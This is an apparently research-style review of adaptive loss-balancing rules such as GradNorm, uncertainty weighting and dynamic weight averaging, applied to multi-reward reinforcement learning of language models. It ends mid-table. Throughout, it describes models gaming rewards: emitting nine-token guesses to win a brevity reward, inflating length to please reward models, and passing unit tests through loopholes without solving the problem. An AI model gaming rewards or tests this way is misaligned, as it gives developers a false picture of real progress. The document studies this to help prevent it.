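# Adaptive loss balancing with gameable rewards: do the weights follow real progress?

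## Several objectives, one training signal, and rewards that can be gamed

Adaptive loss balancing is a family of methods for training one model on several objectives at once. Each objective is a number, either a loss, which training pushes down, or a reward, which training pushes up. The methods give each objective a weight and adjust the weights during training. Researchers designed three of the best-known methods, GradNorm, uncertainty weighting and dynamic weight averaging, for losses computed against true labels. Developers of language models now have a similar problem balancing rewards, many of which are imperfect because the score can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure.

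*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. The correctness reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The brevity reward was 1 if the response was shorter than 200 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Training used the sum of the two rewards, equally weighted. The trained model wrote about 9 tokens per problem, giving only an answer with no working. With four attempts at each held-out problem, it solved 13.8% of them, compared with 14.0% before training. The same model trained on correctness alone solved 48.1%, at 328 tokens per response. The combined reward made responses much shorter but did not improve accuracy.

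### One number from several

An optimiser improves a single number, so developers have to fold their objectives into one. The ordinary way is a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The same formula works for losses, with L in place of R. Each weight w sets how much its objective contributes to every update and how it trades off against the others. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, one correct answer counts as much as nine short ones. A wrong short answer gets the same total reward as a correct long one if the weights are equal. Equal weighting is a case of symmetric aggregation, which is any rule for combining rewards that gives the same result when the rewards swap places.

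The short answers went wrong because a quick guess can earn more reward than a worked solution. Suppose a worked solution exceeds the length limit and is right with probability p, while a guess stays under the limit and is right with probability g. On average the solution earns w_c·p and the guess earns w_c·g + w_b, where w_c and w_b are the weights on correctness and brevity. The solution earns more only if w_c(p − g) is larger than w_b. With equal weights, p − g would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it has to exceed one ninth, so working the problem out earns more on problems the model solves fairly often, but guessing still earns more on those it seldom solves. The right weight therefore depends on how hard the problems are for the model at that moment.

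Such sums are routine. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes summing an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight, and later including a third reward for the share of words in the intended language. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the fixed weighted sum as common practice and warns that it can steer training toward easier or denser rewards (dense rewards give some signal on most responses), even when each reward is meaningful.

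### Weights that move

Developers have several reasons to let the weights change during training. Objectives differ in scale, so if one loss is in the hundreds and another stays below 1, the larger one dominates the sum only because of its units. They also differ in difficulty, since a model can shorten its answers by stopping early but can raise its accuracy only by reasoning better. And they improve at different speeds, so a weight that suited the first thousand steps may be wrong for the next thousand. The number of training runs needed to test fixed weights in advance also grows quickly. If the first objective's weight is fixed and each of the others has five candidate weights, testing every combination takes five runs with two objectives, 25 with three, and 625 with five.

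An adaptive rule replaces that search with a formula that can use three training statistics. Suppose that over a hundred steps the brevity score rises from 0.05 to 0.60 while correctness rises only from 0.14 to 0.18.

- The level of each score is where it stands now: 0.60 for brevity and 0.18 for correctness.
- The rate of change is how far it has moved: 0.55 against 0.04.
- The spread within a batch is how much the score varies between responses produced at the same stage of training. For a reward that pays 0 or 1 the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, which gives 0.49 for brevity and 0.38 for correctness. It falls to zero when every response succeeds or every response fails.

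DRBO (2025) reweights rewards during training, using rules based on their level or recent change. MO-GRPO (2026) divides each reward by its spread before adding the rewards together.

The same statistic can shift weight to different objectives, depending on the rule that uses it. A slow-favouring rule gives more weight to objectives that lag or improve slowly, which in the example would be correctness. A fast-favouring rule gives more weight to whatever improves fastest or already has the lowest loss, which would be brevity. Both rules use only the scores. A falling loss against true labels on fresh data is real progress, but if the score is a learned or improvised reward, neither rule can distinguish real gains from false ones.

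### Reward models and reward hacking

No program can check helpfulness or tone the way it can check a mathematics answer against a reference, so developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual method. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Engineers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number r, and fit it so that the probability of an annotator preferring response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for a gives about 88%.

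That formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero, which makes it awkward to use in a rule that depends on the score's level. A rule that compares this score with the success rate of a 0-or-1 check is comparing two quantities without a common scale.

Wu's (2025) survey, *Sailing by the Stars*, compares learned reward models with rewards that need no trained scorer, such as fixed rules. A learned model is flexible enough to serve many tasks, but it needs costly preference data and may carry biases that training can exploit. Rules are simpler and usually more stable, but they seldom transfer to other tasks. DeepSeek's developers used only rules for reasoning tasks because they had found that learned reward models could be exploited in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports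 one run in which the score from a helpfulness reward model rose while results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell.

Training cannot observe the true objective, which is what the developers want, directly or in full. It instead uses proxy rewards, which are scores computed by rules or reward models. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers performance on the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea by comparing policies, where a policy is a model's whole way of behaving. A proxy and a true objective are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

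Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. The proxy and the owner's values rank these two options in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counted both the attic and the bedroom, it would still omit the kitchen, but no two choices of rooms would be ranked in opposite orders.

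If a proxy reward is hackable, some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Training may not find that change, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a policy trained on a hackable proxy may do well or badly. Almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this too restrictive, and argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Knowing that a reward is hackable is therefore little help in setting weights. It is more important to know which policy training will reach, and that depends partly on the weights.

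In the brevity example, the correctness and brevity rewards both measured what they were meant to measure, since a 9-token answer really is short. The failure came from adding them together. Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking and define it as a property of the combined reward, where the policy that maximises the combined reward does worse on the true objective than some policy with a lower combined reward.

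Reweighting can also replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. Raising the penalty's weight shortened the responses as intended, so measuring length alone would have suggested success. But the higher weight also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. With the weight at zero, confidence and accuracy didn't change, so the penalty caused the shift.

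### Easy rewards and exploitable rewards

A reward is easy if its score rises quickly under training, whether or not the gain is real. A reward is exploitable (or gameable) if its score can rise without any improvement in the true objective, or in the part of that objective the reward stands for. Some rewards are easy but not exploitable, some are exploitable but not easy, and others are both or neither.

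A format check is easy to satisfy and valid. DeepSeek's format reward required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. A model can learn this early in training, and the tags are all the reward was meant to produce.

A length-biased reward is easy to raise and can be exploited. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained models against reward models learned from three sets of preference data, then compared outputs of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, a set of long-form answers to questions, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups of similar length. Some 98% of the gain came from writing more, as the average output grew from 100 tokens to 230. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half the gain remained after controlling for length, so the size of the problem varies a good deal with the data. Fein, Lamparth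 and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found length bias in all five reward models they tested, including one that led a standard benchmark. The direction of the bias also varied, as an older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, overcorrected and penalised long correct answers.

In mathematics, correctness is hard to achieve and, for practical purposes, a valid criterion. A lucky guess occasionally passes, but no known shortcut reliably produces the right number. Li and colleagues describe correctness as the harder and slower criterion in all their settings.

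Unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as specified, can be hard to pass honestly and still be exploitable. Reasoning models have learned to pass them without solving the coding problem. A reward based on such tests may look hard for a long time, then suddenly become easy when the model finds a loophole.

A loss-balancing rule can measure how easy an objective is from its training curve. The curve may not show whether the objective's reward can be gamed, because the score can rise in the same way whether the model is learning the task or exploiting a loophole.

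### From reward to update: GRPO

Much of the recent evidence comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to save computation. Earlier practice trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of responses and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of response i, which sets the direction and size of the update, is

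Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, because the standard deviation is zero when all rewards in a group are equal. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the values also depend on the convention used for the standard deviation; the figures below use the convention that divides by the number of responses.

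Here are four responses to one problem, with correctness and brevity added at equal weight:

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer is reinforced as much as each of the two wrong short ones, so this group reinforces short guessing more than mathematics. At the next step the model samples more short guesses, and the imbalance grows.

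Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fix the problem in this group: the correct answer's advantage rises to +1.72 and the short wrong answers fall to −0.48. But if the first response had also been wrong, the rewards would be 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Dividing by their standard deviation of 0.05 would then give the short answers an advantage of +1, the same as under equal weights. Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO's division cancels the small weight on brevity whenever no response in the group is correct.

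MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately and adds the results. In the original group, the correct answer then gets +0.73 and each short wrong one +0.42, because a success that only one response in four achieves has a higher standardised score than a success shared by half of them. When no response is correct, the correctness reward has no spread and contributes nothing, so the update again rewards only brevity.

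### The question

There are four main views on whether rules that adjust weights by observed scores end up favouring the reward that is easiest to exploit. The first is that weight does shift toward whichever reward is easiest to raise, so adaptive rules speed up the collapse or at least fail to stop it. The second is that a rule can protect the hard, valid reward from the easy one by moving weight toward the objective that lags. The third is that no scheme that treats the rewards alike is safe, so developers must give one objective priority. The fourth is that well-tuned fixed weights do as well as adaptive ones, which would leave adaptive rules with little to offer.

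## How GradNorm, uncertainty weighting and dynamic weight averaging set their weights

All three rules come from computer vision, where one network often produces several outputs from the same photograph. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, depth estimation gives its distance from the camera, and surface-normal estimation gives the direction the surface faces at that point. The tasks share most of the network, but each has its own final layers and its own loss, computed against annotated or measured labels. Training minimises the weighted sum of these losses.

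A task's weight scales its gradient, which lists the rate at which the task's loss changes with each network parameter. The optimiser adds the weighted gradients and uses the sum to update the shared parameters. The norm, or length, of a task's weighted gradient measures how strongly the task influences that update. Two tasks with equal weights can influence it very differently because their unweighted gradients can differ in norm.

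Uncertainty weighting sets its weights from the level of each loss, while dynamic weight averaging uses each loss's recent rate of change. GradNorm uses the gradient norms and how far each loss has fallen since training began. None of the three methods uses the spread within a batch.

### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), in *GradNorm*, set out to make all tasks train at similar rates. They reasoned that a task dominates training by producing large gradients, so a remedy should act on gradient sizes directly. At each training step t, their algorithm does the following:

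1. It divides each task's current loss by its initial loss, L̃ᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(t) / Lᵢ(0). A task whose loss has halved has a loss ratio of 0.5, whatever the units.
2. It divides each loss ratio by the average ratio over all tasks. The result, rᵢ(t), is the relative inverse training rate, which is above 1 for a task that lags behind the others and below 1 for a task that is ahead.
3. It measures the norm Gᵢ(t) of each task's weighted gradient, usually at the last layer the tasks share, and averages these norms to get Ḡ(t).
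4. It sets a target norm for each task, Ḡ(t) × [rᵢ(t)]^α, so a task that lags gets a larger target.
5. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the total mismatch, Σ|Gᵢ(t) − Ḡ(t)[rᵢ(t)]^α|, while holding the targets constant.
6. It rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

GradNorm holds the targets constant because the weights could otherwise reduce the mismatch by drifting toward zero. It rescales the weights because raising them overall would act like raising the learning rate. Measuring the gradients added about 5% to training time on the main dataset, since the algorithm needs them at only one layer.

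The exponent α is the only new setting the user has to choose. At α = 0, every task has the same target gradient size regardless of progress. Higher values slow the fast tasks more. Chen and colleagues used 0.12 for artificial tasks that differed only in scale, and 1.5 for most of their work on real images. In one artificial test, the outputs of one task were 100 times larger in scale than those of the other. Under equal weights, the larger-scale task kept the other from learning, and GradNorm corrected this by raising the smaller-scale task's weight.

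The main tests used NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with depth measurements. These are the errors on test images for the standard version, which has 795 training images (lower is better):

| Weighting | Depth (metres) | Segmentation | Surface normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 1.038 | 70.0 | 0.169 |
| Equal weights | 0.944 | 70.1 | 0.192 |
| Static weights from a GradNorm run | 0.939 | 67.5 | 0.171 |
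| GradNorm, α = 1.5 | 0.925 | 67.8 | 0.174 |

For the static row, Chen and colleagues averaged each task's weight over a GradNorm run, then trained a new network with the weights fixed at those averages. That network did slightly better than GradNorm on segmentation and surface normals, and worse on depth. On the first two tasks, then, the benefit came from finding good weights, and changing them during training added nothing.

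On a larger version of the dataset, with 90,000 images and room-corner labels instead of segmentation labels, the results depended on the network design. The static weights again did marginally better on two of the three tasks with one design, but GradNorm did better on all three with the other, where its depth error was 0.663 against 0.695 for the static weights. The tables have no error bars, so the smallest differences mean little. Chen and colleagues also trained 100 networks with random fixed weights for 15,000 of the usual 80,000 steps. None matched GradNorm at the same point in training, and networks whose weights were closer to GradNorm's averages tended to do better.

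On the larger dataset, GradNorm improved depth estimation by giving it less weight. Depth learned fastest, and under equal weights it overfitted, so its falling training loss overstated its real progress on new images. GradNorm favours slower-learning tasks, and with α = 1.5 it reduced the depth weight to below 0.10. The training loss for depth ended much higher than under equal weights, but its error on test images was about 5% lower.

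The same preference for slow tasks can waste weight on tasks that have stopped improving. Chen and colleagues also used a dataset of about 13,000 photographs of faces, whose tasks included locating facial landmarks and classifying gender, smiling, glasses and head pose. The glasses and pose classifiers always settled on predicting the most common answer and stopped improving. A stalled task like this keeps a high loss ratio, and GradNorm cannot tell from that ratio alone whether more weight would help, so it tends to go on raising the task's weight. The paper suggests detecting such tasks during training and removing them from the weight update.

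### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derived their weights from a model of noise. They treat each label as the network's prediction plus a random error with variance σ². The variance is the same for every input but differs between tasks, a property statisticians call homoscedastic uncertainty. Assume the errors follow a normal distribution, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the labels, and drop the constants. Each task then contributes

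L / (2σ²) + log σ

where L is the squared error. Training adjusts σ for each task along with the network's own parameters. The first term multiplies the loss by 1/(2σ²), so a task with noisier labels counts for less. The second term penalises a large σ. Without it, training could shrink the total simply by inflating σ until the task no longer counted. Kendall and colleagues point out that learning the weights of a plain weighted sum fails for this reason, because the weights quickly go to zero.

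With L held fixed, the derivative of the objective with respect to σ is −L/σ³ + 1/σ, which is zero when σ² = L. Training therefore moves the noise variance σ² toward the loss L, where the task's weight is 1/(2L). At these optimal values, a task with a loss of 0.1 gets ten times the weight of a task with a loss of 1.

*Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) uses this kind of closed-form solution in place of a learned σ. The optimal weight is always inversely proportional to the loss L, but the constant depends on the type of loss. The weight is 1/L for absolute error and, under the approximation that Kendall and colleagues use, 1/(2L) for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

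This makes the method unaffected by units. If a developer switches from metres to centimetres and an absolute-error loss becomes 100 times larger, its weight becomes 100 times smaller. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that any rescaling of a loss cancels out when the weights are optimal. This prevents one loss from dominating the sum only because its numbers are larger.

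Substituting σ² = L back into the formula gives ½ + ½ log L. As *Multi-Loss Weighting with Coefficient of Variations* (2020) observes, uncertainty weighting with the optimal variance amounts to minimising the sum of the logarithms of the losses. Halving a loss therefore lowers the total by the same amount whether it falls from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01. As a loss approaches zero, its weight grows without limit, so training can keep focusing on an objective that is already nearly perfect.

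Kendall and colleagues define σ² as noise that more training data could not remove, but the formula sets it equal to all of the remaining error, including error that remains only because the network has not yet learned the task. A hard task with perfect labels therefore gets a low weight early in training, as if its labels were noisy. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) says the method gives more weight to tasks with less uncertainty. Another survey, *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues, 2020), says it gives more weight to easy tasks and suggests that it suits noisy labels better than clean ones.

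Kendall and colleagues tested the method on CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes, at reduced resolution. Besides segmentation and depth, the network had to tell apart objects of the same kind, such as two cars, by predicting the direction and distance from each pixel to the centre of its object.

| Weighting | Segmentation (% overlap, higher is better) | Object centres (pixels of error) | Depth (pixels of error) |
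|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 59.4 | 4.61 | 0.640 |
| Equal weights | 50.1 | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| Best fixed weights from a grid search | 62.8 | 3.61 | 0.549 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 63.4 | 3.50 | 0.522 |

Segmentation did much worse with equal weights than when trained alone. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from using a grid search to find better fixed weights (0.89 for segmentation, 0.01 for object centres and 0.10 for depth). Uncertainty weighting then improved every task a little more. Kendall and colleagues suggest that the grid search may have been too coarse to find the best fixed weights, or that changing the weights during training may have helped, but their comparison does not separate these explanations. In the full-resolution model, the final weights on segmentation, depth and object centres were in the ratio 43 : 1 : 0.16.

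When Chen and colleagues ran uncertainty weighting on their artificial tasks, training went quickly at first and then deteriorated. The weights have no fixed total, so they all grow as the losses fall, which acts like a rising learning rate.

Kendall and colleagues found that usually no single weighting was best for all the tasks, and they end by asking whether multi-task learning is ill-posed without a higher-level goal to judge the balance by. The formula for σ includes no such goal, and weights each task by how well the network predicts its labels, regardless of how much the task matters.

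### Dynamic weight averaging

Liu, Johns and Davison (2018), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention*, wanted the effect of GradNorm without having to measure gradients. Their rule needs only the loss values. For each task k it takes the ratio of the last two losses,

sₖ = Lₖ(t − 1) / Lₖ(t − 2)

and turns the ratios into weights with a softmax, a formula that converts any set of numbers into positive shares:

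λₖ(t) = K × exp(sₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / T)

Here K is the number of tasks, so the weights always add up to K. A loss that falls quickly has a low ratio and gets a lower weight than one that barely moves, whose ratio is near 1. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights respond to these ratios, and a very large T makes the weights all equal. Liu and colleagues used T = 2, which they found worked best across their network designs. They averaged each loss over an epoch (one pass through the training data) to reduce random variation. They set the ratios to 1 for the first two rounds.

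At that temperature, no task's weight can exceed another's by more than a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65, as long as losses are positive and falling, because every ratio then lies between 0 and 1. The difference is usually far smaller. For example, if one loss falls by 5% in an epoch and another by 1%, the slower task gets 2% more weight.

The rule also ignores the size of the losses. Measuring a loss in units 100 times smaller leaves its ratio and weight unchanged but makes its gradient 100 times larger. Vandenhende and colleagues warn that users have to balance the magnitudes of the losses beforehand, or some tasks may still overwhelm the rest. GradNorm avoids this problem because it sets targets for the gradients themselves.

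Published descriptions of dynamic weight averaging sometimes reverse its direction. *FAR-AMTN* (2026), a paper on recognising facial attributes, says that the rule gives easy tasks higher weights because they improve faster, and proposes a modified rule to help the hard tasks. In fact, the formula gives an easy task a lower weight than a hard one while the easy task is improving faster. The easy task's weight can rise above that of a task still making progress only after the easy task levels off. The original rule remains in use. *M2H* (2025) applies it with T = 2 to four losses in a system that interprets images from a single camera, and says its advantage over GradNorm is that it needs no extra gradient computations.

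The 2018 paper mainly presented a new network architecture, which Liu and colleagues tested with equal weights, uncertainty weighting and dynamic weight averaging. They left out GradNorm because it requires choosing a layer for each architecture. On CityScapes, switching from equal weights to dynamic weight averaging changed the segmentation score by no more than 0.25 percentage points in any of the five multi-task networks. On NYUv2, it helped some designs more. In a cross-stitch network, an older design that mixes features between separate networks, the segmentation score rose from 14.7% to 16.1% and depth error fell from 0.648 to 0.592. In the new architecture, the segmentation score fell from 17.7% to 17.2% and depth error rose slightly.

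In the notes published with their code, Liu, Johns and Davison say that designing a better network usually helps more than finding better task weights. They also note that the formula for scoring segmentation changed in November 2020, so the published scores are not comparable with later ones.

### One pair of losses under all three rules

Suppose loss A falls from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.25 over three epochs, while loss B falls only from 1.0 to 0.95 to 0.90.

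Under GradNorm, the loss ratios are 0.25 for A and 0.90 for B, with an average of 0.575. Dividing each ratio by the average gives relative inverse training rates of 0.43 and 1.57. Raising these to the power α = 1.5 gives 0.29 and 1.96, so B's target gradient norm is about 6.8 times A's. This factor depends heavily on α. Vandenhende and colleagues print the rule without the exponent, which amounts to α = 1 and would make the factor 3.6. With α = 0.12, it would be only 1.2.

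Under dynamic weight averaging, the ratios of the last two losses are 0.25/0.5 = 0.50 for A and 0.90/0.95 = 0.95 for B. With T = 2, the weights are 0.89 and 1.11, so B gets about 1.25 times A's weight. Uncertainty weighting makes each weight proportional to the inverse of the current loss, which is 1/0.25 = 4 for A and 1/0.90 = 1.11 for B, so A gets 3.6 times B's weight.

GradNorm and dynamic weight averaging therefore give more weight to objectives whose losses fall slowly, while uncertainty weighting favours the objective whose loss has fallen furthest, because that loss is also the lowest here.

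The three results are not directly comparable, because GradNorm's figure is a ratio of weighted gradients and the other two are ratios of weights. A's gradient shrinks as its loss falls. For a squared error L = e², the slope with respect to the error e is 2e, which is proportional to √L. If the two tasks are otherwise alike, B's unweighted gradient is √0.90/√0.25, or about 1.9, times A's. The next table uses that assumption to convert between weights and weighted gradients on the shared layers.

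| Rule | Weight of B relative to A | Pull of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1.9 |
| GradNorm, α = 1.5 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Dynamic weight averaging, T = 2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Under uncertainty weighting, A has 3.6 times B's weight but pulls only 1.9 times as hard, so the weight ratio overstates A's influence. Under the two slow-favouring rules, B pulls harder than its weight suggests. The GradNorm row gives the rule's target values, which its weights approach only gradually.

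Chen and colleagues saw this kind of disagreement in their face experiments. Uncertainty weighting tended to raise the weight on locating landmarks relative to the classification tasks, while GradNorm often cut it to 0.01 or less. On the larger images, the gender classification error was 18.6% with equal weights, 38.1% with uncertainty weighting and 14.4% with GradNorm. GradNorm also had the lowest landmark error of the three, despite the tiny weight. This comparison comes from the team that developed GradNorm. The labels were true, so a lagging classifier did need more training.

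GradNorm and dynamic weight averaging can also favor different objectives because they measure progress over different periods. Suppose that in the next epoch A stays at 0.25 while B falls from 0.90 to 0.85. A's latest ratio is now 1.0 and B's is 0.94, so dynamic weight averaging gives A slightly more weight than B. GradNorm compares both losses with their starting values and still gives B a target more than six times A's. An objective that rises quickly and then levels off therefore stays down-weighted under GradNorm as long as the others lag, but regains its weight under dynamic weight averaging within an epoch or two.

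### From losses to rewards

All three rules rely on the loss being zero when no error is left, so that a loss ratio of 0.5 means half the error is gone. To use a reward in these rules, a developer has to convert it into a loss, most simply by subtracting it from a constant, L = c − R. If a check gives a reward of 0 or 1, setting c = 1 makes the loss equal to the failure rate, so a loss of zero means there are no failures.

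A reward model offers no such choice of c, because its scores have no natural zero. Suppose the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With c = 1, the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a ratio of 0.50. With c = 2, it falls from 1.8 to 1.4, a ratio of 0.78, so the same improvement looks much slower.

With fixed weights, the constant has no effect on training. It disappears when the optimiser takes the gradient, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average reward. With an adaptive rule, the weights depend on the value of the loss as well as its slope, so the constant can change which objective gets priority.

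Take two reward models, X and Y. X's average score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and Y's from 0.2 to 0.3, and c = 1 for both. Now subtract 9 from every score that X gives. Its predicted preferences stay the same, but its loss goes from 9.8 to 9.4 instead of from 0.8 to 0.4. All three rules reverse their choice:

| Rule | Favoured with the original scores | Favoured after subtracting 9 from X |
|---|---|---|
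| GradNorm, α = 1.5 | Y, 2.3 times the target gradient norm | X, 1.1 times |
| Dynamic weight averaging, T = 2 | Y, 1.2 times the weight | X, 1.04 times |
| Uncertainty weighting | X, 1.75 times the weight | Y, 13 times |

The labels "slow-favouring" and "fast-favouring" therefore hold only if the losses have comparable zeros. These rules were built to handle differences of scale, and they mostly do, since multiplying a loss by a constant leaves its ratios unchanged. None of the three formulas corrects for a constant added to a loss.

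If c is smaller than the reward, the loss becomes negative and the formulas fail more seriously. In uncertainty weighting, L/(2σ²) + log σ then has no minimum. It keeps falling as σ shrinks toward zero, so the weight 1/(2σ²) grows without limit. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* states that the method works only for positive losses.

A negative loss can also reverse dynamic weight averaging, so that a task gains weight for improving. In their 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues print the loss for surface normals as minus the average agreement between the predicted and true directions, where perfect agreement is 1. If agreement improves from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss goes from −0.5 to −0.8. The ratio of the new loss to the old is then 1.6, so the task would gain weight by the printed formula. If the loss were one minus the agreement, it would fall from 0.5 to 0.2,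 and the ratio would be 0.4. Both versions of the loss have the same gradients.

A developer can set a zero point for a reward model's scores by comparing each response with a fixed reference response to the same prompt, which cancels the unknown constant. The negative logarithm of the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the new response can then serve as the loss, since it is always positive. If the new responses go from level with the reference to 2 points ahead, this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, a ratio of 0.18. If the reference is instead 3 points stronger than the initial responses, the same 2-point gain lowers the loss from 3.05 to 1.31, a ratio of 0.43. The weights therefore depend on the choice of reference instead of the choice of constant.

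Dynamic Task Prioritization, described in a survey by Vandenhende and colleagues, instead uses a performance measure κ that already runs from 0 to 1, such as accuracy. It sets each weight to −(1 − κ)^γ log κ, where γ controls how sharply the weight drops for easy tasks. In the earlier example of a model at 0.18 on correctness and 0.60 on brevity, γ = 1 would give correctness 6.9 times the weight of brevity. Like uncertainty weighting, the rule uses the level of the score, but it favours the opposite objective. It suits scores with a known floor and ceiling, so it does not apply directly to the raw output of a reward model.

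The value of the loss in reinforcement learning code does not measure progress, which matters to a developer thinking of using it to set the weights. This loss is a surrogate, constructed so that its gradient points toward higher reward. In GRPO, the code multiplies each response's advantage by the ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it (strictly, token by token). The surrogate loss is minus the average of these products over the group. At the first update after sampling, the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the loss is minus the average advantage. Advantages in a group average to zero by construction, so the loss is then zero whether the model solves 5% of its problems or 95%.

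When the surrogate is zero, dynamic weight averaging would divide zero by zero, and uncertainty weighting would try to set an infinite weight. Further updates on the same responses move the surrogate away from zero, but the next batch resets it. Some versions add a penalty for departing from the original model, which makes the total positive, but the penalty measures how far the model has moved, not whether it has improved. An adaptive rule for rewards therefore has to track some other statistic, such as the average reward in each batch, and the choice of which reward counts as zero then matters again.

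GradNorm also depends on gradient norms, which causes another difficulty with rewards. Under GRPO, a correctness reward produces no gradient when no response in the group is correct. GradNorm would set a high target gradient norm for correctness because it lags, but no weight can enlarge a gradient of zero. Correctness therefore gains no influence until the model produces at least one correct answer.

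## The view that weighting follows whichever reward is easiest to raise

On the most pessimistic view of multi-reward training, effort goes to whichever reward gives the strongest immediate signal, that reward is usually the exploitable one, and adaptive weights speed up this process. There is good evidence that effort concentrates on some rewards at the expense of others, but much less evidence that it concentrates on exploitable rewards because they are easy.

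### Hidden weights in a summed reward

Training can concentrate on some rewards even when nobody chooses the weights. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyses GRPO on the plain sum of several rewards by calculating the correlation between each reward and the advantage. A reward effectively controls the update when this correlation is near 1 and has almost no influence when it is near 0.

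The derivation is short. GRPO gets the advantage by subtracting the mean from the total reward and dividing by its standard deviation σ, which leaves correlations unchanged, so a reward Rᵢ has the same correlation with the advantage as with the total. Its covariance with the total is its own variance, σᵢ², plus its covariances with the other rewards. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)) / (σ σᵢ)

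For uncorrelated rewards this reduces to σᵢ/σ. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, and the reward with the larger spread accounts for 96% of the variance in the advantage. The formula is exact only for infinitely large groups, and real groups give noisy estimates of it.

Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not help, because the imbalance comes from adding the rewards together. Ichihara and colleagues show that Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division, has the same correlations. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, also warns about summing rewards before normalising them.

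However, spread also depends on units and noise, so a large spread does not mean a reward is easy to raise. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its spread by ten, but the reward is just as hard to raise.

In one of Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, the noisiest reward dominated training even though it was the hardest to learn from. A small network chose repeatedly among 50 options and received three rewards, which on average ranked the options in the same order. The rewards differed mainly in their random noise, with standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, although the least noisy one identified good options almost perfectly.

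### A translation model that stopped translating

In their main experiments, Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score for accuracy, and the other was jReadability, a measure of how easy Japanese text is to read. They then used GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, to measure how often each trained model's translations were better than the untrained model's.

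| Model | Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
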